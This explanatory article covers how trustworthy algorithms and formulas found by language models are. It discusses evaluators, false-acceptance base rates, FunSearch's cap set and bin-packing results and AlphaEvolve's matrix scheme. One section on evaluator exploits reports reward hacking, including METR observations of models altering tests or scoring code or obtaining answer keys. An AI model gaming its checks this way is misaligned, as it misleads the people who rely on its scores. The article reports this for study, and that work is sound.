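# Reliability of algorithms and formulas discovered by language models

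## What can go wrong in a machine-written algorithm, and what an evaluator checks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text, including computer code and mathematics, by predicting what comes next. Since 2023 researchers have used them to look for new scientific results, such as faster algorithms, rules of thumb for packing and scheduling, unusually large mathematical objects, and formulas that fit a set of measurements. Some of these results have held up when checked, but others that looked just as good turned out to be wrong, or correct but long known. To tell them apart, researchers pair the model with an evaluator, which is code or a proof checker that runs or inspects the model's output and returns a score, a rejection or an error message. How much anyone can trust a machine-written algorithm depends largely on what the evaluator checks.

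### Why plausible output can be false

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, which most people call hallucination. Applied to algorithms, a confabulation is a plausible output that is false or does not work as described, such as a sorting program that does not sort. NIST attributes the problem to the models' design. Their output approximates the statistics of their training text, and a statistically likely continuation may be false.

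*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that after its first round of training, a model makes errors in writing statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Sorting is hard when the facts follow no pattern, and writing is harder still. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training leaves much of the problem in place because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Working code follows more of a pattern than birthdays do, but a new algorithm is by definition missing from the training text, even though the text has many examples of what algorithms look like.

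Mathematical confabulations can be hard to spot. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model from 2025, write eight proofs for three research questions, and none was correct. Most of the references were real papers, and the audit confirmed no invented ones, but every proof relied on an important unjustified claim. In one, the model declared two probability measures equivalent, added "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. The claim is false in three dimensions, which is what the question was testing. Much stronger models also make mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved mathematics problems, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of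 them within a day over a sign error.

### The loop of proposing and scoring

The usual arrangement goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues built around an evaluator that "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas" (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). A person writes the evaluator and usually a simple starting program. The model then proposes a candidate, meaning a program, construction or formula that the evaluator has yet to judge. The evaluator discards candidates that crash or produce invalid output and scores the rest. The system stores the scored candidates, puts some of the best into the model's next prompt, and asks for a better one. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in evolutionary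 terms, with the model supplying the mutations and the score serving as fitness.

Later systems vary this loop. Some that Leleu and colleagues review have the model reflect on why one program scored better than another, or put ideas from strong programs back into the prompt. Leleu and colleagues change how the system picks old candidates for the model to improve. The choice of search strategy may matter less than one would expect. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies with the same budget, in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems. The evaluator is harder to do without, because no other component of the basic loop checks anything. If it gives a bad candidate a high score, the system stores that candidate and feeds it back to the model like any other.

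### Correct, new and sound

An evaluator checks whether a machine-written result is correct, whether it is new, and whether theory supports it beyond the tested instances. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a model proposes n² + n + 41 as a formula for generating prime numbers. The formula is correct for every integer n from 0 to 39, but it is not new, because Leonhard Euler published a version of it in 1772. Those forty successes also don't show that it works for the next input, and it fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

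A formula can only be judged correct with respect to a particular claim about it. The same forty tests are consistent with both the true claim that the formula gives primes for n up to 39 and the false claim that it does so for every n. A result is theoretically sound when an argument, not only test results, shows why the method works and on which inputs.

A result is novel if nobody already knew it, in the same or an equivalent form, when its discoverers announced it. An evaluator can rarely check this, since it gives a rediscovered algorithm the same score as a new one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues offer a partial remedy: if a candidate beats the best-known result on an established open problem, the model cannot simply have retrieved it from its training data. This is good evidence of novelty, but it depends on correctly identifying the best-known result. Leleu and colleagues call judging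 the originality of such findings "inherently challenging", because it often takes specialists and extensive collaboration.

### False acceptance and the base rate

An evaluator can pass a candidate that lacks the property claimed for it (a false acceptance) or turn away one that has it (a false rejection). Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives". *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives examples of false acceptance from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with tests attached. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on empty input, which no test had tried. A third was so slow that it ran out of time on the large inputs in a more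 thorough set of tests.

A false rejection loses a good candidate, but a search can often find another one. A false acceptance ends up among the results, and it may also be harder to notice because people look into failures more readily than successes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), an audit of the checkers in a benchmark for coding agents, lists 28 defects, of which 24 made checkers reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. In all but one case, the benchmark's builders had at first blamed the model. For one task, the three strongest models had written real numerical solvers, but the checker never required one, so their passing scores were no evidence that they could build a solver.

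Even an evaluator with a low false acceptance rate can accept mostly spurious candidates if real improvements are rarer still. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 is a real improvement, and that the evaluator passes every real one and wrongly passes 0.1% of the rest. For every 10,000 candidates, it passes the one real improvement and, on average, about ten spurious ones. About 91% of accepted candidates are therefore spurious, even though the evaluator classifies 99.9% of all candidates correctly.

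Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of all candidates that are correct, τ the probability that the evaluator passes a correct candidate, and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. Then:

share of accepted candidates that are correct = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

With the numbers above, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999), or about 9%. For that share to reach 90%, f would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. If f is zero, every accepted candidate is correct, no matter how rare correct candidates are.

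The length of the search does not appear in the formula, so drawing more candidates cannot raise the share above this ceiling. The ceiling matters little in a short search. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the chance of ending with a correct answer by at most f times the number of candidates, which is one percentage point for ten candidates and f = 0.1%. In a long search, false acceptances are practically certain. At the rates in the example, a million candidates, roughly the number that Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew, would produce about 1,000 false acceptances and 100 real improvements.

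People also tend to run long searches on hard problems, where p is smaller. Stroebl and colleagues found that models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts and that false acceptances were more likely on the remaining ones. In the example, if real improvements were ten times rarer, 99% of accepted candidates would be spurious. Feedback may make this worse, because in an evolving search a spurious candidate with a high score becomes a model for later ones, whereas Iyengar's formula treats candidates as independent draws. Where scores are noisy, picking the highest also favours candidates that were lucky.

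The share of wrong programs that an evaluator passes, f, also depends on which model wrote them. Iyengar compared HumanEval's original tests with a much larger set of tests for the same exercises. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes are subtler. The stronger model's accepted programs are still more likely to be right, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because it writes many more correct programs. But an evaluator that was strict enough for an older model may not be strict enough for a newer one, so someone has to measure f again when the model changes.

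### Evaluator exploits

Some false acceptances are accidents, but others result from the search itself. The search favors candidates with higher scores, and exploiting a flaw in the evaluator can be the easiest way to raise a score. Scoring well through such a flaw without solving the task is called an evaluator exploit, or reward hacking.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a buggy sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A sorting program must also keep all the items, which the tests didn't check.

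GenProg contained no language model and had no plausible intent to cheat. In its 2025 writing on AI evaluations, NIST also sets aside what a model intended or understood. A measurement fails when a solution violates the intent of the people who set the task, whatever produced the solution. Modern models have more ways to violate that intent because they can often write and run code while they work. NIST cites observations by METR, an organization that tests AI models, of models changing the tests or the scoring code, or obtaining the answer used to check their work.

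### Four kinds of evaluator

How much an acceptance is worth depends on what kind of evaluator gave it.

Some problems ask for one finite object with a property that a computer can check completely. One example is finding a large group of mutual strangers among 100 people, some of whom know each other. A computer can check a proposed group of 20 by looking up 190 pairs. Finding the largest such group is far harder in general, which is why Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe problems of this sort as "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". If the checking code is right, an object that passes an exact check has the required property. The check does not show that no larger group exists, and it does not settle the problem for 200 people.

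Most programs have to work on far more inputs than anyone could try, so the evaluator runs them on a sample. Passing shows only that the program gave the right output on those inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes unit tests, the short tests that programmers attach to their code, as a black-box approach, meaning that they compare the program's output with the expected output and ignore how the program produced it. How strongly a pass suggests that the program works on other inputs depends on how well the sample represents them. For example, a program that works only for positive numbers will pass if the sample contains only positive numbers.

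Many practical problems have no single right output, so the evaluator scores each candidate to compare it with others. For a rule that loads parcels into vans, the evaluator might count the vans needed for a file of past orders or run the rule in a simulated warehouse. For a formula that predicts a physical quantity, it computes the error on a set of measurements. A good score shows only that the candidate did well on that data or in that simulator. The candidate may do worse in actual use, because new orders may differ from past ones and every simulator leaves something out.

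A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The evaluator is then a proof assistant, software such as Lean in which a small trusted program checks every step. It rejects a claim that is asserted to be a fundamental result but not proved. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat a proof checker as an evaluator with no false acceptances. Acceptance establishes that the theorem holds exactly as written, so the wording deserves a close look.

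Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean, passed the test suite and then proved the code correct (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*). In an earlier talk, de Moura summed up how proof differs from testing: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem is a little narrower. It guarantees that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, at every compression level, for data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). The result is correct and proved, but it converts an existing library and so is not a new algorithm. The theorem also doesn't cover how small the compressed data is. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem with the same wording, so an evaluator needs other evidence that the program makes files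 smaller, such as running it on some files.

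## FunSearch: cap sets and online bin packing

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that FunSearch's evaluator guards against confabulations, and they supported this with results on two problems. The first is the cap set problem in pure mathematics, where a computer can completely check a proposed answer. The second is online bin packing, where a program assigns items to bins as they arrive, and a computer can only measure how well the program does on sample data. Other researchers have since confirmed both results, but the bin-packing programs work well only on data much like the data used to find them.

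### How FunSearch works

A FunSearch user usually supplies the starting program as a skeleton, which is complete except for one function that the model repeatedly rewrites. For cap sets, the skeleton builds a set one point at a time, trying the points with the highest priority first. The function assigns these priorities, and its starting version gives every point a priority of zero.

To get a new version of a function, FunSearch puts two earlier ones into a prompt, labeled "priority_v0" and "priority_v1" from worse to better, and adds the header of an unwritten function, "priority_v2". The language model then completes the code. When choosing the earlier versions, FunSearch favors high scores and, among versions with the same scores, shorter code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model specialized in programming, and chose it for speed rather than quality because the search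 needed many samples.

The evaluator inserts the new function into the skeleton and runs the program in a sandbox with no internet access. Romera-Paredes and colleagues allowed 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for a cap set program, and five minutes and 5 GB for a bin-packing program. FunSearch discards programs that crash, give invalid output, or exceed these limits, as well as those whose new function calls an earlier version of itself.

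A search like this can get stuck making small changes to one mediocre program. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, called islands, and takes both programs in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in a grid, no three of which lie on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Addition wraps around after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points lie on a line if they add up to zero in every position.

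In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. There are four ways to pick three of them, and the sums are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). None of these is (0,0), so no three of the points lie on a line. The set would no longer be a cap set if it also included (2,2), because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which equals (0,0) modulo 3.

The cap set problem asks how large a cap set can be in n dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, which allow too many possible sets to try them all. The largest known cap set there had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size. In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch matched the best known sizes but did not beat them.

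The low success rate affects how much computation the search needs, but it has no bearing on whether the result is right. To check the 512 points, a computer takes each of the 130,816 pairs, works out the one point that would complete a line with them, and checks that this point is not in the set. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classes the claim as one that a finite calculation can settle. Anyone with the list can do that calculation without trusting the model, FunSearch or Google DeepMind. If the list passes, it proves that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points, however the list was found.

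The skeleton also makes it hard for the model to produce an invalid set. Each time the skeleton adds a point, it rules out every other point that would complete a line, so a nonsensical priority function leads to a small cap set rather than an invalid one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, by Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rebuilds FunSearch for working mathematicians and keeps this design, in which human-written code enforces the rules and the model only suggests what to try first.

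### From one finite set to all dimensions

Mathematicians care even more about how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c(n) points, the growth rate is the limit of c(n)^(1/n). This limit is at least 2, because the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, and at most about 2.756.

Any cap set gives a lower bound on this rate. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in more dimensions, whose size is the product of the two sizes. Repeating this with the 512-point set gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. Mathematicians already had a lower bound of 2.2180, so the eight-dimensional record did not improve it.

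The improvement came from a separate search for admissible sets. An admissible set is a finite collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that satisfies certain conditions on every pair and every three of its members. A theorem from before FunSearch guarantees that such a set can be used to combine small cap sets into large ones. A computer can check the admissible set, and the theorem extends the result to infinitely many dimensions. The growth rate is therefore proven, even though FunSearch never tested a high-dimensional cap set.

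FunSearch's first large admissible set raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and later ones raised it to 2.2202. In 1,000 dimensions, the increase from 2.2180 to 2.2202 amounts to a factor of about 2.7. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report 15 runs for admissible sets, all of which beat the old bound, so this search was much more dependable than the one for the 512-point set.

FunSearch's bound of 2.2202 is no longer the record. *X-evolve* (2025), another search that uses language models, raised it slightly to 2.2203. Lu (2026) then proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that the rate is above 2.2292, improving on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on 2.2180. FunSearch's bound is still correct, since a higher lower bound does not contradict it.

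### What the mathematicians learned from the programs

FunSearch returns a program that generates a set, and the program can be easier to learn from than a bare list of the set's points. In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) quote Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, as saying of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

The program for the 512-point set repeatedly compared positions at opposite ends of the list, such as the second and the last. This led the team to count how many of these mirrored pairs matched. They used that count and the positions of the zeros to write explicit rules for which points belong to the set. The rules resembled those for the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

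Reading the code helped more with admissible sets. One program treated the 12 positions in a list as four groups of three, and rotating the positions within a group did not change the priority. The finished set could still have lacked this symmetry, because the skeleton skips points that break the rules, but the team checked and found that the set was symmetric. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets of this kind are symmetric, yet all three successful runs had produced a symmetric one. The team then told FunSearch to look only for symmetric sets, which left far fewer possibilities and made it practical to search in up to 24 dimensions. This raised their result from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

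*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) gave a fuller explanation of the 512-point set three years later. It describes a general way to turn certain cap sets into larger ones with two more dimensions. The starting set must stay the same when the 1s and 2s are swapped in two chosen positions. If it has s points, and c of them have zeros in both positions, the new set has 4(s + c) points. For the Hill cap, s is 112 and c is 16, which gives 4 × 128 = 512. Holden confirmed that the result is FunSearch's set in different coordinates.

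The 512-point set, still the record in eight dimensions, was new in 2023 but is closely related to a set that mathematicians had known for decades. There is now a proof of why it works as well as a computer check. Holden, who used OpenAI's Codex to help explore and write up the results, also applied the method to a 236-point set from 1994. This gave a 1,104-point cap set in nine dimensions, where the record had been 1,082. Two of the new set's three layers are copies of FunSearch's set.

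### Online bin packing

A bin-packing program has to fit items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, it must place each item before the next one arrives. Two common rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin for each new item. The skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

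Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran separate searches for two kinds of data. In the first, item sizes were spread evenly between 20 and 100, and each bin had a capacity of 150. The search used 20 lists of 120 items, and the team used another 20 lists of 250 items to pick the best program. In the second, item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve similar to those in many real scheduling problems, and each bin had a capacity of 100. This search used five lists of 5,000 items, and the team used five more to pick the best program.

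They then tested the chosen programs on lists they had not used in the search. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which an online program usually cannot reach.

| Item sizes | Test lists | Items per list | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even spread | 20 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread | 20 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
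| Even spread | 20 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread | 20 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 5 | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 1 | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The gains on this kind of data grow with the number of items and are consistent across runs. All ten runs on Weibull data beat both standard rules. The runs' average excess was 0.44% on lists of 10,000 items.

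The program for evenly spread sizes is a list of thresholds. It scores a bin highly if the item would leave a gap of 7 or less, and the tightest fits score highest. If there is no such bin, it prefers one where the gap would be more than 21. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and two bins have room for it, one with 75 units left and one with 100. Best fit picks the first and leaves a gap of 15, which is useless because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved program picks the second and leaves 40, which a later item may fill.

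This explains why the program does well on the test data, but doesn't prove that it will do well on other data. The evaluator counted bins accurately, but the lists it used contained no small items. If every item had size 10, the program would put only 12 in each bin, because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20. Best fit would put 15 in each bin, so the evolved program would need 25% more bins. A cap set doesn't need testing on new data, because the claim about it concerns only the points in the set.

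### How far the heuristics generalize

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested three of FunSearch's heuristics, two from a later language-model system and five hand-made rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall. The threshold program came second and was close to best fit on most datasets, but it was not the sole winner on any. A second FunSearch program for evenly spread sizes was the sole winner on one dataset and ranked eighth overall.

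The program for Weibull data came last on every dataset, including one with Weibull-distributed sizes and the same bin capacity but different parameters. It averaged 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 5.85% for best fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had written that their heuristic "generalizes" and had shown this for longer lists, but it did not generalize to lists with a different mix of sizes. Adjusting the numbers in the programs barely changed their overall performance, so Sim and colleagues concluded that the programs themselves were too specialized.

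Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, studied why the programs work. They confirmed the gain on evenly spread item sizes, where the threshold program used about 2% fewer bins than best fit on 1,000 new lists of 500 items. On lists of fewer than 90 items, best fit did better on average. They attribute this to the program keeping space open for later items, which helps only if enough of them arrive. They also found that five of the program's ten thresholds have no effect.

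The Weibull program is much harder to understand. It calculates a score for each bin from a formula, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to work out what this does. Roughly, the program uses a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin that would have more than about 20 units left, or starts a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code. Being able to read the program therefore helped much less than it had with cap sets.

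Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It accepts a tight fit if the gap left in the bin is at most a, and otherwise looks for a bin where the gap would be at least about b. With suitable values, this rule beat FunSearch's programs on the data they had evolved for, by 0.71% on evenly spread item sizes and 0.12% on Weibull sizes. It also adapted to other distributions, but each one needs new values, which took minutes to find on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

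Their study also weakens the case that the bin-packing result was a new discovery. They found no earlier research on online packing with these distributions, so FunSearch had no record to beat. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves cite older evolved heuristics that outperformed best fit by remembering earlier items. FunSearch's exact programs may well have been new, but beating best fit is much weaker evidence of novelty than beating a record that specialists had worked on for decades.

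### Ernest Davis's criticisms

*Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is an early, skeptical review of FunSearch. Later work supports some of its criticisms better than others.

FunSearch's prompt gives the model some information about the problem. The function that the model completes has a comment explaining that it sets the priority for adding a point to the cap set, so Davis was not quite right that the model is never told what problem it is working on. But the prompt leaves out the rest of the skeleton, so the model does not see how the program will use its function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also say that the model probably makes little use of the context. Davis's broader point, that the results are not evidence of mathematical understanding, therefore stands.

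The language model, Codey, still contributes a good deal. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with random changes to the code and searched for an admissible set of 3,003 members. After more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 members short. With Codey, two of five runs found the full set within 2.5 million programs. According to figures Davis obtained, the best run started 1,161 members short, cut the shortfall to 468 after 840 calls to the model, and reached the target after about 1.7 million calls. Codey seems to have proposed more promising changes than the random method did, which is useful even without any insight into cap sets.

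Davis also suspected that a more sophisticated skeleton would work better. The limited evidence so far does not favor this idea. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried letting the function depend on the points already in the set, and got no improvement. *Greedy capsets* (Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch, 2025) studied a skeleton that starts with the whole grid and repeatedly removes the point that lies on the most remaining lines. It always ends with 2^n points, which is only 256 in eight dimensions. Neither test covers the more complex search methods that Davis suggested, such as swapping points in and out of a set.

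Another dispute concerns why FunSearch works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that it finds solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a very short program can generate them. Davis objects that, if running time did not matter, about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. The objection is sound, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, while FunSearch gives programs only 30 seconds to run. It would be more accurate to say that FunSearch favors programs that are both short and fast, since it also favors shorter code when it builds a prompt.

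Davis asked how many other problems the team had tried, and whether it had reported only the successes. Readers cannot tell from the published success rates, such as 4 runs in 140, because these cover only problems on which FunSearch succeeded. The answers matter for predicting whether FunSearch will work on a new problem, but they do not affect whether the 512-point set is valid.

Davis saw no clear case that FunSearch had contributed much more to mathematics than earlier AI systems. Better growth rates followed in quick succession, which fits that view, but the eight-dimensional record has lasted longer and led to Holden's larger set. Davis found the exchange between FunSearch and Ellenberg the most interesting part of the project, gave Ellenberg nearly all the credit for it, and doubted that anyone could predict whether it would happen again. Holden's work is a second case of a mathematician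 learning something from FunSearch's output, but the Weibull program shows that readable code does not always lead to understanding.

Finally, Davis thought that FunSearch would be useful for very few problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that it works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one part to evolve. Davis guessed that it would not work at all without them. FunSearch has since had some success in number theory and programming contests, so it suits a wider range of problems than Davis's review suggests. These uses still rely on an evaluator and a human-written skeleton. Davis also saw almost no reason to expect the progress on "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges" that DeepMind's announcement had predicted. The bin-packing results somewhat support that doubt, since a company whose items differed from the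 test data would usually have done better with best fit. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole programs instead of a single function, but it still depends on an evaluator.

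## AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme: exact to check, hard to call new

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A laptop can confirm that the scheme works, but it is much harder to say whether it was new. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (14 May 2025), presented it as an improvement on an algorithm from 1969, but the mathematician Igor Kaporin had published a similar result six months earlier.

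### How AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch evolved at most about 20. The user marks the parts of the code that may change, and the evaluator can return several scores. The prompts include the scores of earlier programs, and the user can add instructions, equations or whole papers. The language model usually replies with edits to an existing program, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.

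Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in the *AlphaEvolve* white paper that the system needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. It used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better suggestions. Because it needs fewer samples, it can use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single candidate. The evaluator can save time by starting with easy tests and dropping candidates that do badly.

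AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication scheme indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such schemes. It started with a standard numerical optimizer, which begins with random coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce an error. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve altered the optimizer and its starting values, added random noise, and rewrote the error measure to favor whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes from several random starts, then scored it on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

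### Why a scheme is an algebraic identity

Each entry in a matrix product combines a row of the first matrix, A, with a column of the second, B. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The ordinary method needs two multiplications for each of the four entries, or eight in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write as follows:

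- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Strassen's formula for the top left entry is p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆. To check it, one multiplies out the brackets:

| Term | Multiplied out |
|---|---|
| p₅ | a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂ |
| p₄ | a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂ |
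| −p₂ | −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂ |
| p₆ | a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁ |

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, which leaves a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, as required. The calculation uses letters rather than particular numbers, so the formula is right for every pair of 2×2 matrices. The other three entries can be checked the same way.

A 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications has the same form. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in a list of unsolved problems, writes the general identity as

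AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ

Here r is the number of multiplications, which is 48 for AlphaEvolve's scheme. Each L(A) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A, and each R(B) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B. The scheme multiplies these two sums, and the matrix P gives how much of the product to add to each of the 16 output entries. Each multiplication therefore has 3 × 16 = 48 coefficients, and the whole scheme has 48 × 48 = 2,304.

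The identity holds if every product of an entry of A and an entry of B appears in each output entry exactly as often as it should. This gives one equation for each choice of an entry aᵢⱼ, an entry bₖₗ and an output entry in row m and column n:

sum over all 48 multiplications of L(i,j) × R(k,l) × P(m,n) = 1 if j = k, m = i and n = l, and 0 otherwise

Here L(i,j) is the weight that L gives to aᵢⱼ, and similarly for R and P. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of these equations, known as the Brent equations. Of these, 64 have a 1 on the right-hand side and the rest have a 0. The table of these ones and zeros is the matrix multiplication tensor, and a solution with r multiplications is called a rank-r decomposition of it.

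The equations are also equivalent to a set of tests. Each test multiplies a matrix A that has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else by a matrix B of the same kind. There are 256 such pairs, each with 16 output entries to check, which again makes 4,096. Any other pair of matrices is a weighted combination of these pairs, and the scheme's output for it is the same weighted combination of their outputs, so passing the 256 tests proves that the scheme works on every input. Bin-packing programs don't have this structure, so the same argument doesn't apply to them.

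### From approximate numbers to exact coefficients

Solving the equations is much harder than checking a solution. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* reports that 400 attempts to train a neural network from random starting points all failed to find a 48-multiplication scheme, although one exists.

A numerical search also works with decimals, so it ends with coefficients such as 0.4998 or −1.0003. The left-hand side of an equation might come to 0.9996 where it should be 1. An exact solution may or may not exist nearby. According to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), 46 multiplications are enough to approximate the product of two 4×4 matrices as closely as one likes, yet the best exact scheme for ordinary numbers uses 48. An evaluator that accepted any sufficiently small error could therefore pass a 46-multiplication scheme that is never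 exactly right.

Novikov and colleagues avoid this by having the evaluator round every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer. In the example, 0.4998 becomes 1/2 and −1.0003 becomes −1. A computer can then check the equations without rounding error. If rounding moves a coefficient to the wrong value, at least one equation fails, so rounding cannot make a bad scheme pass. It may, however, lose a good scheme that needs a coefficient such as 1/3.

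As with cap sets, the quality of the search doesn't affect whether an accepted result is right. AlphaEvolve's search deliberately adds noise to the target it tries to match. One term should also push both the real and the imaginary part of each coefficient toward a multiple of one half, but, apparently by mistake, it penalizes only whichever part is closer. A coefficient of 1/2 + 0.3i therefore gets no penalty from that term. Such quirks can make the search slower or faster, but they don't change the 4,096 equations that a result must satisfy.

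Other people have also checked the scheme. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, posted on a forum for the algebra software Maple a week after the announcement, includes a worksheet that builds and verifies the formulas. Epoch AI is now asking for a scheme with 47 multiplications, and its checker rejects decimals, so even 0.5 has to be written as 1/2.

### Which record did it break?

The ordinary method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and Strassen's takes 49. Strassen's method treats each matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks and uses seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers. Before AlphaEvolve, several schemes already used fewer than 49, but most of them work only under extra conditions.

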